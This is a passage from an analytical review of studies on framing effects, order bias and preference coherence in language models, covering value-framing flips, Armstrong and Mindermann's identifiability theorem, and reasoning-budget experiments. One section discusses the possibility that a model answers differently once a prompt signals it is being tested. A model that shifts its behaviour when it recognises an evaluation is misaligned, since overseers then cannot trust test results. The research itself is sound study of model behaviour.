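| Vivid | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% | About 0 |

Without the baseline, vivid language would seem to change up to 17% of decisions. But paraphrases with no intended slant changed just as many.

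The comparison between framings and paraphrases is biased because the researchers designed each framing to push the model away from its original choice, while a paraphrase can push either way. If the two pushed equally hard, framings would cause twice as many flips, because a paraphrase would push against the original choice only half the time. Value framings flip choices about twice as often as paraphrases do, so this difference in direction could explain the whole gap.

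However, Hwang and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. The average movement was 0.40 to 0.69 with value framing and 0.10 to 0.16 with paraphrases, so it was at least 2.5 times as large with value framing. Aim could at most double the average, so value framing must also have had a stronger effect.

The value framing sometimes made a stronger case for one choice because it changed the facts. In one original dilemma, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might" end human civilization, while the value-framed version calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice the only way to prevent it. It is reasonable for a model to respond differently to these two texts. Yet this example received the highest possible score in the researchers' automated quality check, which included a test of whether the facts had stayed the same. The 0.213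 difference therefore combines framing effects with reasonable responses to new information.

Their remedy, VALIGN, leaves the model's weights alone. It adds an instruction to rely on core values, and it changes the hidden state at one layer while the model reads the prompt. The change pushes the state towards a direction associated with the model's stated values and removes directions that respond to time framing and vividness. Overall flip rates fell in all three models:

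| Model | Flips before VALIGN | Flips with VALIGN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

The Llama result shows that a network of this size can be much less sensitive to these rewordings with little extra computation. It doesn't establish that the sensitivity was contingent, because a network that flips less often may also make worse choices.

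Asking the models to be objective, or to reason first, raised the flip rates to 50% or more. These prompts also changed the models' answers to the original dilemmas, so the flips may come from the added instructions as well as the framing.

### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Models' training text includes many descriptions of the outbreak problem and of how people usually answer it. A model that gives the usual human answers may therefore be reproducing a pattern from that text rather than choosing for the reasons people do. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether its content was familiar.

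The named prompts identified the psychological effect under study, while the unnamed prompts presented the same choice as a routine task. The familiar content was the disease outbreak. The invented content was a fictional logistics failure with the same structure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B answered about 160 times under each wording in each condition, with these framing effects:

| Content | Experiment unnamed | Experiment named |
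| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.019 | 0.787 |

People choose the sure option about 50 percentage points more often under the gain wording than under the loss wording. The model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model took the sure option in the outbreak problem 99.4% of the time under the gain wording but 37.5% under the loss wording.

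Limited computation is a poor explanation for this difference. If the network were too small to recognise that saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, it would have the same difficulty without the label. The few words in the label don't change the size of the network or the arithmetic, but they do link the prompt to descriptions of framing experiments in the training text.

If the aim is to save as many people as possible on average, a model could also avoid the framing effect without doing any worse, since both options save an average of 200. It could, for example, always take the sure option. By that standard, the framing effect in the named condition is a contingent inconsistency.

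The framing effect was larger for the invented logistics failure (0.787) than for the familiar outbreak problem (0.619). This suggests that the model had learned a general script, because recalling the published percentages for the outbreak problem should have made the effect larger for that problem. In the script, people in framing experiments take the sure option when the choice is about gains and gamble when it is about losses. However, Bose tested only one familiar scenario and one invented one, so the difference may come from some other feature of the two stories.

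The near-zero effects in the unnamed condition could hide real sensitivity to wording, because the model chose the sure option close to 100% of the time. If it picked the sure option 99.4% of the time under one wording and 97.4% under the other, the framing effect would be only 0.020, but the odds of picking the sure option would have fallen by a factor of more than four. The same change in odds would lower a 50% rate to 18%.

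Another of Bose's conditions partly addresses this concern. It added a sentence describing the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement. With that sentence, the model took the sure option only about half the time in the unnamed condition, which left plenty of room for a framing effect. The effect was 0.037 for the outbreak and −0.144 for the logistics failure, so the human pattern still didn't appear.

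When the prompt contained both this sentence and the name of the experiment, the effect reversed, to −0.319 for the outbreak and −0.456 for the logistics failure. The model gambled more when the choice was described in terms of gains. A contrarian who knew the expected result might answer this way, which fits a learned script. But the sentence could also have changed how the model responded to risk for some other reason.

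### What the contamination test leaves open

The named condition may not reveal a preference, because a model told that it is taking part in a replication of a famous study may interpret this as a request to answer like a typical participant. The framing effect would then result from the model correctly doing the task as it understood it.

Bose also points out that the model might respond to any sign that someone is testing it, not to framing experiments in particular. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the model the outbreak problem but calling it an anchoring study. The effect should disappear if the model is following a script about framing, but it might remain if the model is responding to being tested. Bose has not yet run this test.

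Naming an experiment in the prompt doesn't always produce its famous result. In Asch's conformity experiment, several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. On the classic version of the task, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. Two Llama models almost never followed the group with either prompt. Even when the prompt named the sunk-cost effect, gpt-oss-120B didn't show this tendency to continue a failing project because of past spending.

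*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) gives another reason not to explain every human-like result this way. Two models usually recognised the Trust Game, an experiment about sharing money, but failed to reproduce how people play it. GPT-OSS-120b, which Bose also tested, reproduced people's answers in a different experiment without having to recognise it.

A script about famous experiments also probably doesn't explain the changes in advice that Zhang and colleagues found, because their prompts look like ordinary questions from users and don't mention psychology. The models may instead have learned that people who talk about failure usually receive more cautious advice. That would still be an effect of training, but nobody has tested this explanation by changing the training text.

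### What differences between models and wordings imply about cause

Models of similar size can have different framing effects, so size alone doesn't determine them. Hwang and colleagues' three main models have 7 or 8 billion parameters each, but time framing caused 18 percentage points more flips than paraphrases in Qwen, compared with 7 points more in Llama and Mistral. Differences in training are a natural explanation, although the models also differ in some details of their architecture. The contrast between DeepSeek and Mistral in the voting study is much larger but harder to interpret, because Wang and Zhang tested only three models from each family and didn't match them for size.

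These differences don't show whether the less sensitive models choose better, since a model that always answered "A" in the voting study would be perfectly stable.

Vivid language caused no more flips than paraphrases did, but value framing caused many more. If models simply had trouble with unfamiliar sentences, rewordings of similar extent should cause similar numbers of flips, so the models were evidently responding to what the value framing emphasised or added. The flips caused by paraphrases are more likely to reflect a general weakness in processing language, though some of them probably come from near-ties and variation between runs.

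The direction of a framing effect can also differ between tests. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative wordings of social stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". When the text gave too little information to choose between two groups, models' answers were on average about twice as biased if the question had a negative tone. In a test of open-ended responses, all eight models gave harmful responses more often when the stereotype was worded positively. The wordings are not exactly equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional, and the two tests measure different kinds of bias. Still, the results are evidence against a general tendency for negative wording to make models' answers worse.

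Limited computation might explain why a model fails to notice that two descriptions are equivalent, but not why it favours a particular answer under each one. Training could explain that preference. In the voting study, for instance, a model might fail to work out that A is safe under the collective wording, and then follow a learned preference for the option that the prompt links with everyone surviving. A single framing effect can therefore depend on both a limit and training, and its direction alone can't rule out a contribution from the limit. Giving a model more information about the options doesn't always reduce the effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the framing gap in most models, but the gap was larger in two of the six.

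## Whether choices alone can separate preferences from errors of computation

A choice depends on what the chooser prefers and on how well it works out which option fits that preference. A framing effect could come from either. Limited computation is a natural explanation for a mistake in working out the best option, but not for the preference itself, so telling the two apart helps to find the cause.

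The slow train in the earlier example costs €40 under one wording and "€70 with a €30 discount" under another. If a model picks the fast train under the first wording and the slow train under the second, it may value only low prices and short journeys but subtract the discount twice. Or it may correctly work out a price of €40 but also value discounts for their own sake, counting a €30 discount as worth €30. Either way, it ranks the slow train as if it cost €10. Both explanations also predict the same choices for every other price and discount, so no further choices between tickets could tell them apart.

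### Why more choices don't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, even for an observer who knows what the chooser would do in every situation. They describe a chooser as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour π. The planner contains all of the chooser's reasoning, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner for which p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

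An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and they show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The chooser values nothing and acts out π by rote.
- The chooser values doing exactly what π prescribes, and always takes the action it values most.
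- The chooser values avoiding what π prescribes, and always takes the action it values least.

Adding a little code to a program for π is enough to produce any of these pairs. No other pair can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward function also produces π. The pair that most people would find reasonable is probably more complex, since it has to specify the size of every bias. The paper argues for this but doesn't prove it.

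Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the reward function is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. A model that tries to find the best train for the traveller and usually succeeds behaves exactly like one that tries to find the worst train and usually fails, and the two descriptions are nearly the same length. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description.

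People still regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. We rely on such an assumption if we reject the second reading of the train example because nobody values a discount for its own sake.

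One could also assume that the chooser makes the best use of limited resources, as in bounded optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumption is extremely difficult to apply to people, and that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker for a trained network when researchers know its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. They can then ask whether the network keeps that error as low as its information allows.

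### Errors that no information cost can excuse

Economists have developed tests for choosers for whom gathering information takes effort. An observer can apply them without knowing what the chooser noticed or how much effort it made. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) applies two of these tests to a neural network.

Suppose that each day one of two railway lines, A or B, is open and the other is closed, with equal probability. A model reads a long traffic bulletin and recommends a line. The user gains 1 if the recommendation matches the open line and 0 otherwise. The model recommends A on 60% of the days when A is open and on 70% of the days when B is open, which gives these shares of all days:

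| | Line A is open | Line B is open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model recommends A | 30% | 35% |
| Model recommends B | 20% | 15% |

When the model recommends A, line A is open with probability 0.30/0.65 ≈ 0.46, so the user would do better to take line B. When the model recommends B, line A is open with probability 0.57, so the user would do better to take line A. Following the model's advice works on 45% of days, and doing the opposite works on 55%.

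The condition that this model violates is called "no improving action switches". Let Pr(s) be the probability of state s, P(a|s) the share of cases in that state in which the model recommends a, and u(a, s) the user's payoff. For every recommendation a that the model gives, and every alternative b,

Σₛ Pr(s) P(a|s) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ Pr(s) P(a|s) u(b, s).

With a = A and b = B, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.35, so the condition fails.

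The length of the bulletin can't explain this error. If reading it took too much computation, the model could ignore it and be right half the time. The model's advice differs between the two kinds of day, so it has evidently taken some information from the bulletin, but it uses that information backwards. Caplin and colleagues point out that one line of code at the end of a program can correct this sort of error by replacing one output with another. Since the correction raises the score and needs almost no computation, the error is resource-forced only if the budget has no room for that line.

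A researcher needs enough runs to establish a violation. With 100 runs for each kind of day, the gap between 60% and 70% is only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a model ignores the bulletin and always recommends whichever line the prompt lists first, and the order is random, it recommends A half the time on both kinds of day. Switching its recommendations wouldn't help, so it passes even though the order alone determines what it recommends. If reading the bulletin took a lot of computation, that could explain this behaviour, but the test can't show that it did.

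### Why the test needs known payoffs

The choices in the table would pass the test if the model's goal were to send the user to the closed line, because the model would then be making good use of weak information. This is the mirror-image pair from the theorem. The pattern counts as an error only if we assume that a match is good.

The size of the payoffs also matters, even when a match is known to be good. Suppose another model recommends A on 60% of the days when A is open and 50% of the days when B is open. It passes if the payoffs are equal, but fails if a match is worth 2 on days when A is open and 1 on days when B is open. After it recommends B, line A is open with probability 0.44, so taking A is worth 0.89 on average and taking B only 0.56.

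A researcher can set the payoffs for a question with a right answer. But when a model chooses between a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast one, the payoffs are the preferences the researcher is trying to discover, so the test can't show whether a framing effect in that choice comes from a preference or an error.

### A network trained under three sets of payoffs

Caplin and colleagues used a task where they could set the payoffs. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. The loss function weighted errors on X-rays with pneumonia by w and errors on the rest by 1 − w. They set w to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and averaged the predictions of 400 training runs for each value.

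These weights change what the network should report. If an X-ray has a probability γ of showing pneumonia, the report that minimises the expected loss is

wγ / (wγ + (1 − w)(1 − γ)).

With w = 0.99, the network should report 57% for an X-ray whose true probability is 1.3%. Someone who didn't know the weight would call the network badly overconfident. The network's reports followed the formula closely for all three weights, so it passed the test for improving switches.

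The researchers then asked whether the network behaved as if it chose the best of a fixed set of ways to read X-rays. If it did, training with a given weight should produce the lowest loss at that weight. They adjusted each network's reports to suit the weight used for scoring, and obtained these losses, multiplied here by 100:

| Weight used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
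| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. The differences were less than half a percent but large enough to reject the fixed-set model (p = 0.001).

A looser model gives each way of reading X-rays its own unknown cost, so a network might not use a better way because its cost is too high. The test, from Caplin and Dean's work on costly information, checks whether exchanging what the networks learned could reduce their total loss. For the weights 0.7 and 0.99, the total is 3.750 + 1.370 = 5.120 when each network is scored with its own weight, and 3.762 + 1.365 = 5.127 after an exchange. The unknown costs cancel out because both totals include the same two networks. The exchange doesn't reduce the total, so costs could explain why training with 0.99 did worse.

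The data were only narrowly consistent with this looser model. The estimates exactly satisfied its condition in just 53% of the resampled data sets.

Caplin and colleagues call the costs "pseudo-costs" because they may have nothing to do with the resources a computer uses, so this result does not show that limited resources caused the extra loss. All the networks had the same architecture, and the weights learned with w = 0.7, plus a simple adjustment to the reports, scored better at w = 0.99 than the weights learned with w = 0.99. The same architecture could therefore have avoided the extra loss, even though the choices fit a model of costly information.

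### Estimating risk aversion separately from precision

When payoffs are unknown, researchers can assume a formula for preferences and another for errors, then estimate both from the same choices. Buchanan and Foster did this in their study of investments. They assume that an investment with an expected return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ percent has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where β measures risk aversion. The log odds of choosing one investment over another are κ times the difference in value. A larger κ means that choices follow the values more precisely.

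For example, if one investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, the second is worth 7 − 419β more than the first. Llama 3.1 8B has an estimated β of 0.009 and κ of 0.039, so the formula predicts that it will choose the second investment 53% of the time. For Gemma 4 31B, with a β of 0.004 and a κ of 1.482, the prediction is over 99.9%.

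Llama's low κ could mean that it compares investments poorly or that it has only a weak preference between them. The formula can't separate these explanations because it fixes the value of one percentage point of return at 1, so any difference in strength of preference appears as a difference in κ.

Systematic errors end up in β, so the estimates separate preference from error only if the errors are unsystematic. If a model read every standard deviation as 10% larger than stated, it would overestimate the variance σ² by 21% and appear about a fifth more risk-averse than it is.

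Buchanan and Foster treat one systematic influence, the position of an option, as an error and cancel it out by presenting each pair in both orders. After this correction, eleven of the twelve models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, where random choice would score 0.5. The twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857.

The same models had severe order effects before the correction. When both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means an even split between the letters and 0 means always picking the same letter. The nearly transitive preferences are therefore a property of the average over two orders, which a user who asks once doesn't see. Treating the effect of position as an error is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires.

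To check their method, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and then estimated β as 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. The method evidently works on a model that follows the formula, but this check can't show that models without such training follow it too.

### Adding limited planning and other errors

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) allow for more kinds of error. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games with a scripted partner. In one game, contributing tokens to a common project costs a player money but increases the two players' total. A model might contribute little because it places a low weight on the partner's earnings or because it fails to consider later rounds.

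The formula has weights for the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. Five other parameters describe how the model turns these preferences into choices: precision, discounting of the future, the chance of planning only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the chance of choosing at random. Economists often treat discounting as a preference, so even the division between preferences and the other parameters depends on judgement.

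Several assumptions make the separation possible. The absolute values of the weights on earnings, inequality and the environment must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would have the same effect as doubling precision. The fit assumes that the model takes into account the partner's rule, which the prompt discloses. The fit also treats good planning as more likely from the start, so when a preference and a planning error explain a low contribution equally well, the result favours the preference.

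The joint fit predicted new choices better than a fit that assumed optimal planning, which is good evidence that the choices don't come from preferences and optimal planning alone. But any other combination of preferences and errors that implied the same behaviour would make the same predictions. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and errors.

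Comparing the estimates across games is a harder test. In one condition, the models were prompted to care only about the environment, so the weight on the environment should have been 1 in every game. The average estimates were 0.88 in the common-project game, 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. Either the models' priorities changed with the game, or the estimate for the resource game partly reflects errors rather than preferences.

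### Beliefs that look like values

Preferences can also be hard to separate from beliefs. If a model flags an insurance claim for investigation, it may believe there is a 10% chance of fraud and count missed fraud as a loss of 100, or it may believe the chance is 20% and count the loss as 50. The expected loss is 10 in both cases.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) estimates how closely choices follow expected utility, given the chooser's own beliefs and values. In its model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × expected utility), so α = 0 means random choice and a very large α means always taking the best option. Fixing the ends of the utility scale lets α be estimated separately from the size of the utilities. In tests on simulated choosers, the method recovered α well but gave little information about beliefs and values.

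Gambles with stated probabilities should help, because the calculation then doesn't depend on the chooser's beliefs. Helzner shows that these gambles make the chooser's values identifiable in principle. But adding them while keeping the total number of choices the same narrowed the uncertainty about those values by less than 1%.

Helzner also varied the sampling temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about urns. The data supported an effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Temperature changes the noise in sampling but not the network's computation, so these results can't show whether a lack of computation caused any errors.

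All three fitted models also assume that a chooser is at least as likely to take a better option as a worse one. This reasonable assumption excludes the mirror-image pair by definition, but no set of choices could have established it.

### What changing the budget or the training adds

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that predict all the same choices under one computation budget. In the discount example, a researcher could let the model generate reasoning tokens to check its arithmetic. If the model had been subtracting the discount twice, it might correct the mistake and rank the slow train by its true price. If it valued discounts for their own sake, better arithmetic would not change its ranking.

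The theorem still applies, because the extra reasoning might have changed what the model values as well as how well it calculates. But the researcher can rely on a narrower assumption, that the model's preferences stay the same when its reasoning budget changes, and can partly check it. If the extra reasoning doesn't change how the model trades time against money when no ticket has a discount, a general change in its preferences is a less likely explanation.

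Abels and colleagues come close to such an experiment by looking at the last round of each game, where planning ahead can't matter. When the models weren't told what to value, they gave their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight in separate questionnaires, but gave the partner's almost none in the games. In the last round, they still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted. Difficulty with planning ahead therefore can't fully explain the difference, although the games may be harder than the questionnaires in other ways.

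Experiments on training can avoid part of the identification problem. A researcher doesn't need to know what the model values, because the score that defines a forced inconsistency comes from outside the model. The training that Buchanan and Foster used to check their method also made Llama 3.1 8B split its choices more evenly between two identical investments. Its score for even splitting rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 at both levels of risk aversion, with no change in the network's size. Training had less consistent effects on a score for whether the odds between two options stay the same when a clearly worse third option is added. That score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.80 in the more risk-averse one.

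## Giving the same model more computation or more context

A researcher who suspects that a limit on computation or context causes an inconsistency can relax the limit and ask the model the same questions again. The usual way is to turn on reasoning, so that the model generates extra tokens before it answers. Its weights stay the same, so differences in training can't explain any change in its answers.

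If the inconsistency disappears with a larger budget, the smaller budget may have made it unavoidable. This was true in the two-ticket example, where a program with enough memory for one ticket chose better and had no order effect. But in other cases, a better program might have avoided the inconsistency within the smaller budget. GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" in close comparisons might disappear if the model reasoned first, but a fixed tie-break rule would have removed the order effect without any reasoning. Comparing results from two budgets alone can't distinguish between these cases.

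If the inconsistency persists with extra computation, the budget may still be too small, or training may never have taught the model to use reasoning to remove inconsistencies. A researcher also has to check that the model actually reasoned more, because the settings meant to control this often have little effect.

### A task where computation is clearly the limit

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, used a logic puzzle to show how limited computation affects models. Each puzzle lists several trials, with the values of up to 16 variables and the outcome for each trial. The model has to find the two variables that determine the outcome under a given rule. When DeepSeek V3 could give only the answer, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the number of variables grew. It did far better when it could write out its reasoning, but still struggled with rules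 such as "exactly one of the two is true".

This is good evidence that V3 couldn't solve the larger puzzles without reasoning tokens, but the same network with different weights might have done better. Sixteen variables make 120 pairs, so checking every pair against 20 trials takes 2,400 simple tests. A pass through a large network involves billions of operations, but it has a fixed number of layers, so comparing these counts doesn't show what the best weights could achieve.

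### The value ladders

Preferences have no correct answers, so researchers have to test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list of 510. They kept outcomes with a property that could be stronger or weaker, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show seven versions of "A human is happy for ten minutes", including the original, that range from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

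GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to choose the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the right order, among other requirements. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

The tested models chose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. Each pair appeared 20 times at temperature zero, 10 times in each order, which took about 420,000 calls per model. Each combination of a ladder and an alternative gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, so each model has 3,000 curves. The monotonicity score is the share of these curves that never fall from one step to the next. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48%.

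A fall in the win rate creates a preference cycle only if the rate drops from above 50% to below 50%. Many falls don't cross that line, although the slides describe a fall as a cycle. For example, a model that picks the fourth step over the alligator 95% of the time and the fifth step over the alligator 90% of the time prefers both steps to the alligator, so there is no cycle. These preferences still violate strong stochastic transitivity if the model prefers the fifth step to the fourth in a direct comparison.

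Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Monotonicity score | Curves with a significant rising trend | Correct direct comparisons of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 95.8% → 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 98.4% → 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 99.0% → 99.4% |
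| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 98.8% → 98.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 97.7% → 94.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 98.6% → 97.5% |

The paper concludes that models are more coherent when given time to reason. The results for the GPT-5.4 models support this, with gains of 17 to 33 percentage points. The results for the other three models don't, since Opus gained 4 points, Nemotron gained 2 and GLM lost 9.

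The gains also weren't larger for models that were allowed more reasoning. The output limit was 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for Standard, but 3,000 for the three models that gained little or declined. The win rate excluded any answer that the limit cut off before the final letter, so some of the change could come from which answers were counted. The wording of the prompt changed too, because the reasoning version included an instruction to take time.

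### What the monotonicity score rewards

A flat curve passes the test, so a model that always rejects the ladder option, however good that option is, gets a perfect score. So does a model that always answers "A", because averaging over the two orders gives every step a win rate of exactly 50%. A model that picks either option at random with equal probability is just as unaffected by the ladder, but with 20 answers per step, only about 0.2% of its curves would pass. The score therefore favours models that are decisive or rigid over models whose answers vary.

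Even a coherent chooser can fail a consistency test because of noise. If its true win rates are 50% on one step and 60% on the next, 20 independent trials per step will show a drop instead of a rise about a fifth of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it.

The other columns of the table suggest that some of the gains in monotonicity score may come from curves that became flatter. The share of curves with a significant rising trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on. Opus with reasoning has the highest monotonicity score but the smallest share of such curves.

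Flat curves can't explain the results of the direct comparisons, where the model picks the better of two steps on the same ladder. Reasoning reduced Nano's error rate there from 4.2% to 1.5%, and Mini and Standard also improved slightly. The three other models got slightly worse. Reasoning therefore probably made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, especially Nano, though by less than the monotonicity score suggests.

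Flaws in the ladders could also cause some falls. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the original 146 ladders, only 9 clearly passed on every step and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers allowed inconclusive ladders into the final set of 100, where they make up at least 91. The fourth step comes from the original list and can be much shorter and plainer than its neighbours. With GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the happiness ladder's win rate against the alligator fell from the third step to the fourth, perhaps partly because of the fourth step's style, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

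Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that models sometimes answer with the same letter regardless of the order of the options. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and called a dilemma "locked" if a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 when its client restricted reasoning, though averaging over the two orders had made it look neutral between the options. With reasoning enabled, it was locked on only 4.

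With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 dilemmas when Won and colleagues ran it through a subscription client and on 7 when they used the ordinary API. With reasoning on, it was locked on 4. That difference of three dilemmas is too small to establish an effect of reasoning, and a model with no preference would be locked on about six by chance. But the DeepSeek result suggests that some apparent indifference disappears once a model has room to reason.

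### The size comparison and the base model

*Incoherent Values?* also challenges the idea that larger models have more coherent preferences. Size here means OpenAI's product tiers, which are Nano, Mini and Standard in ascending order. Mini had the highest monotonicity score of the three both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. Two small models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent.

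However, accuracy in the direct comparisons rose with each tier of GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ministral 3B had the lowest accuracy of any model, at 90.8%. So whether coherence grows with size in this study depends on the measure. A small model can score highly on monotonicity if its choices are steady but insensitive to the ladder.

The lowest score was 10.1%, for the base model of GLM-4.5. The slides call this strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas and that post-training selects among them. But the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave each answer, and the other models from their actual answers. At temperature zero, a model that slightly favours an option picks it nearly every time, so small changes in its preference don't show in its answers. With probabilities, a dip from 51.2% to 51.1% could count as a fall.

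The base model's other results are also consistent with curves that mostly rise but have small dips. A significant rising trend appeared in 87.4% of its curves, more than for most of the post-trained models, and a curve that never changes direction fitted its win rates closely on average (R² = 0.964). According to an appendix, the base model's trend instead ran in the wrong direction, but this is hard to reconcile with a test that counts only rising trends. The gap between 10.1% and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's 79.5% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

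The study also reports that reasoning helped most with topics where models were already fairly consistent. For GPT-5.4 Standard, the score rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion in their training text. But religion has only one ladder, which gives 30 curves, so the rise from 7% to 10% is just one curve.

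### Longer reasoning and familiar biases

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether biases shrink as models reason for longer. It used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

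The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the answer moved in the direction people's answers usually move. On an 11-point scale, a shift of 1.6 points towards an anchor gives a score of 0.16.

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and recorded how many tokens the models actually used on average:

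| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 barely changed the amount of reasoning in three of the four models. GPT-5.1 in effect had only two settings, on and off. Reasoning couldn't be turned off in R1 and Qwen3, which often didn't keep to the lowest positive limit. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) similarly found that the reasoning effort setting had almost no effect on the length of reasoning in arithmetic tasks.

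Within these ranges, the size of the biases didn't reliably fall in any model. In Claude, it changed by 0.003 for each doubling of the reasoning tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. In GPT-5.1, it rose slightly with reasoning. Across all four families, the reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 higher than that of the comparison models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the comparison model was the same model with reasoning off. For the other two families, it was a sibling model, so the training differed as well.

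That interval makes a large average reduction unlikely, but the evidence about each separate bias is much weaker. With five scenarios, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate decline in one bias. The study also doesn't cover very long reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario.

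Anchoring was the clearest bias, with an average score of 0.163 and a positive score in all seven models. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect. The reduction was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

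Framing effects were also large, averaging −0.336, but in the opposite direction from people's. The score for loss aversion was −0.586, and Kraishan notes that a chooser who simply maximised expected value would show the same pattern. This is a problem for the measure because if the best answer differs between the two versions of a scenario, a large score isn't an inconsistency, and we shouldn't expect more reasoning to reduce it. The flat trend in the overall average may therefore combine real biases that reasoning didn't reduce with sensible answers that didn't need to change.

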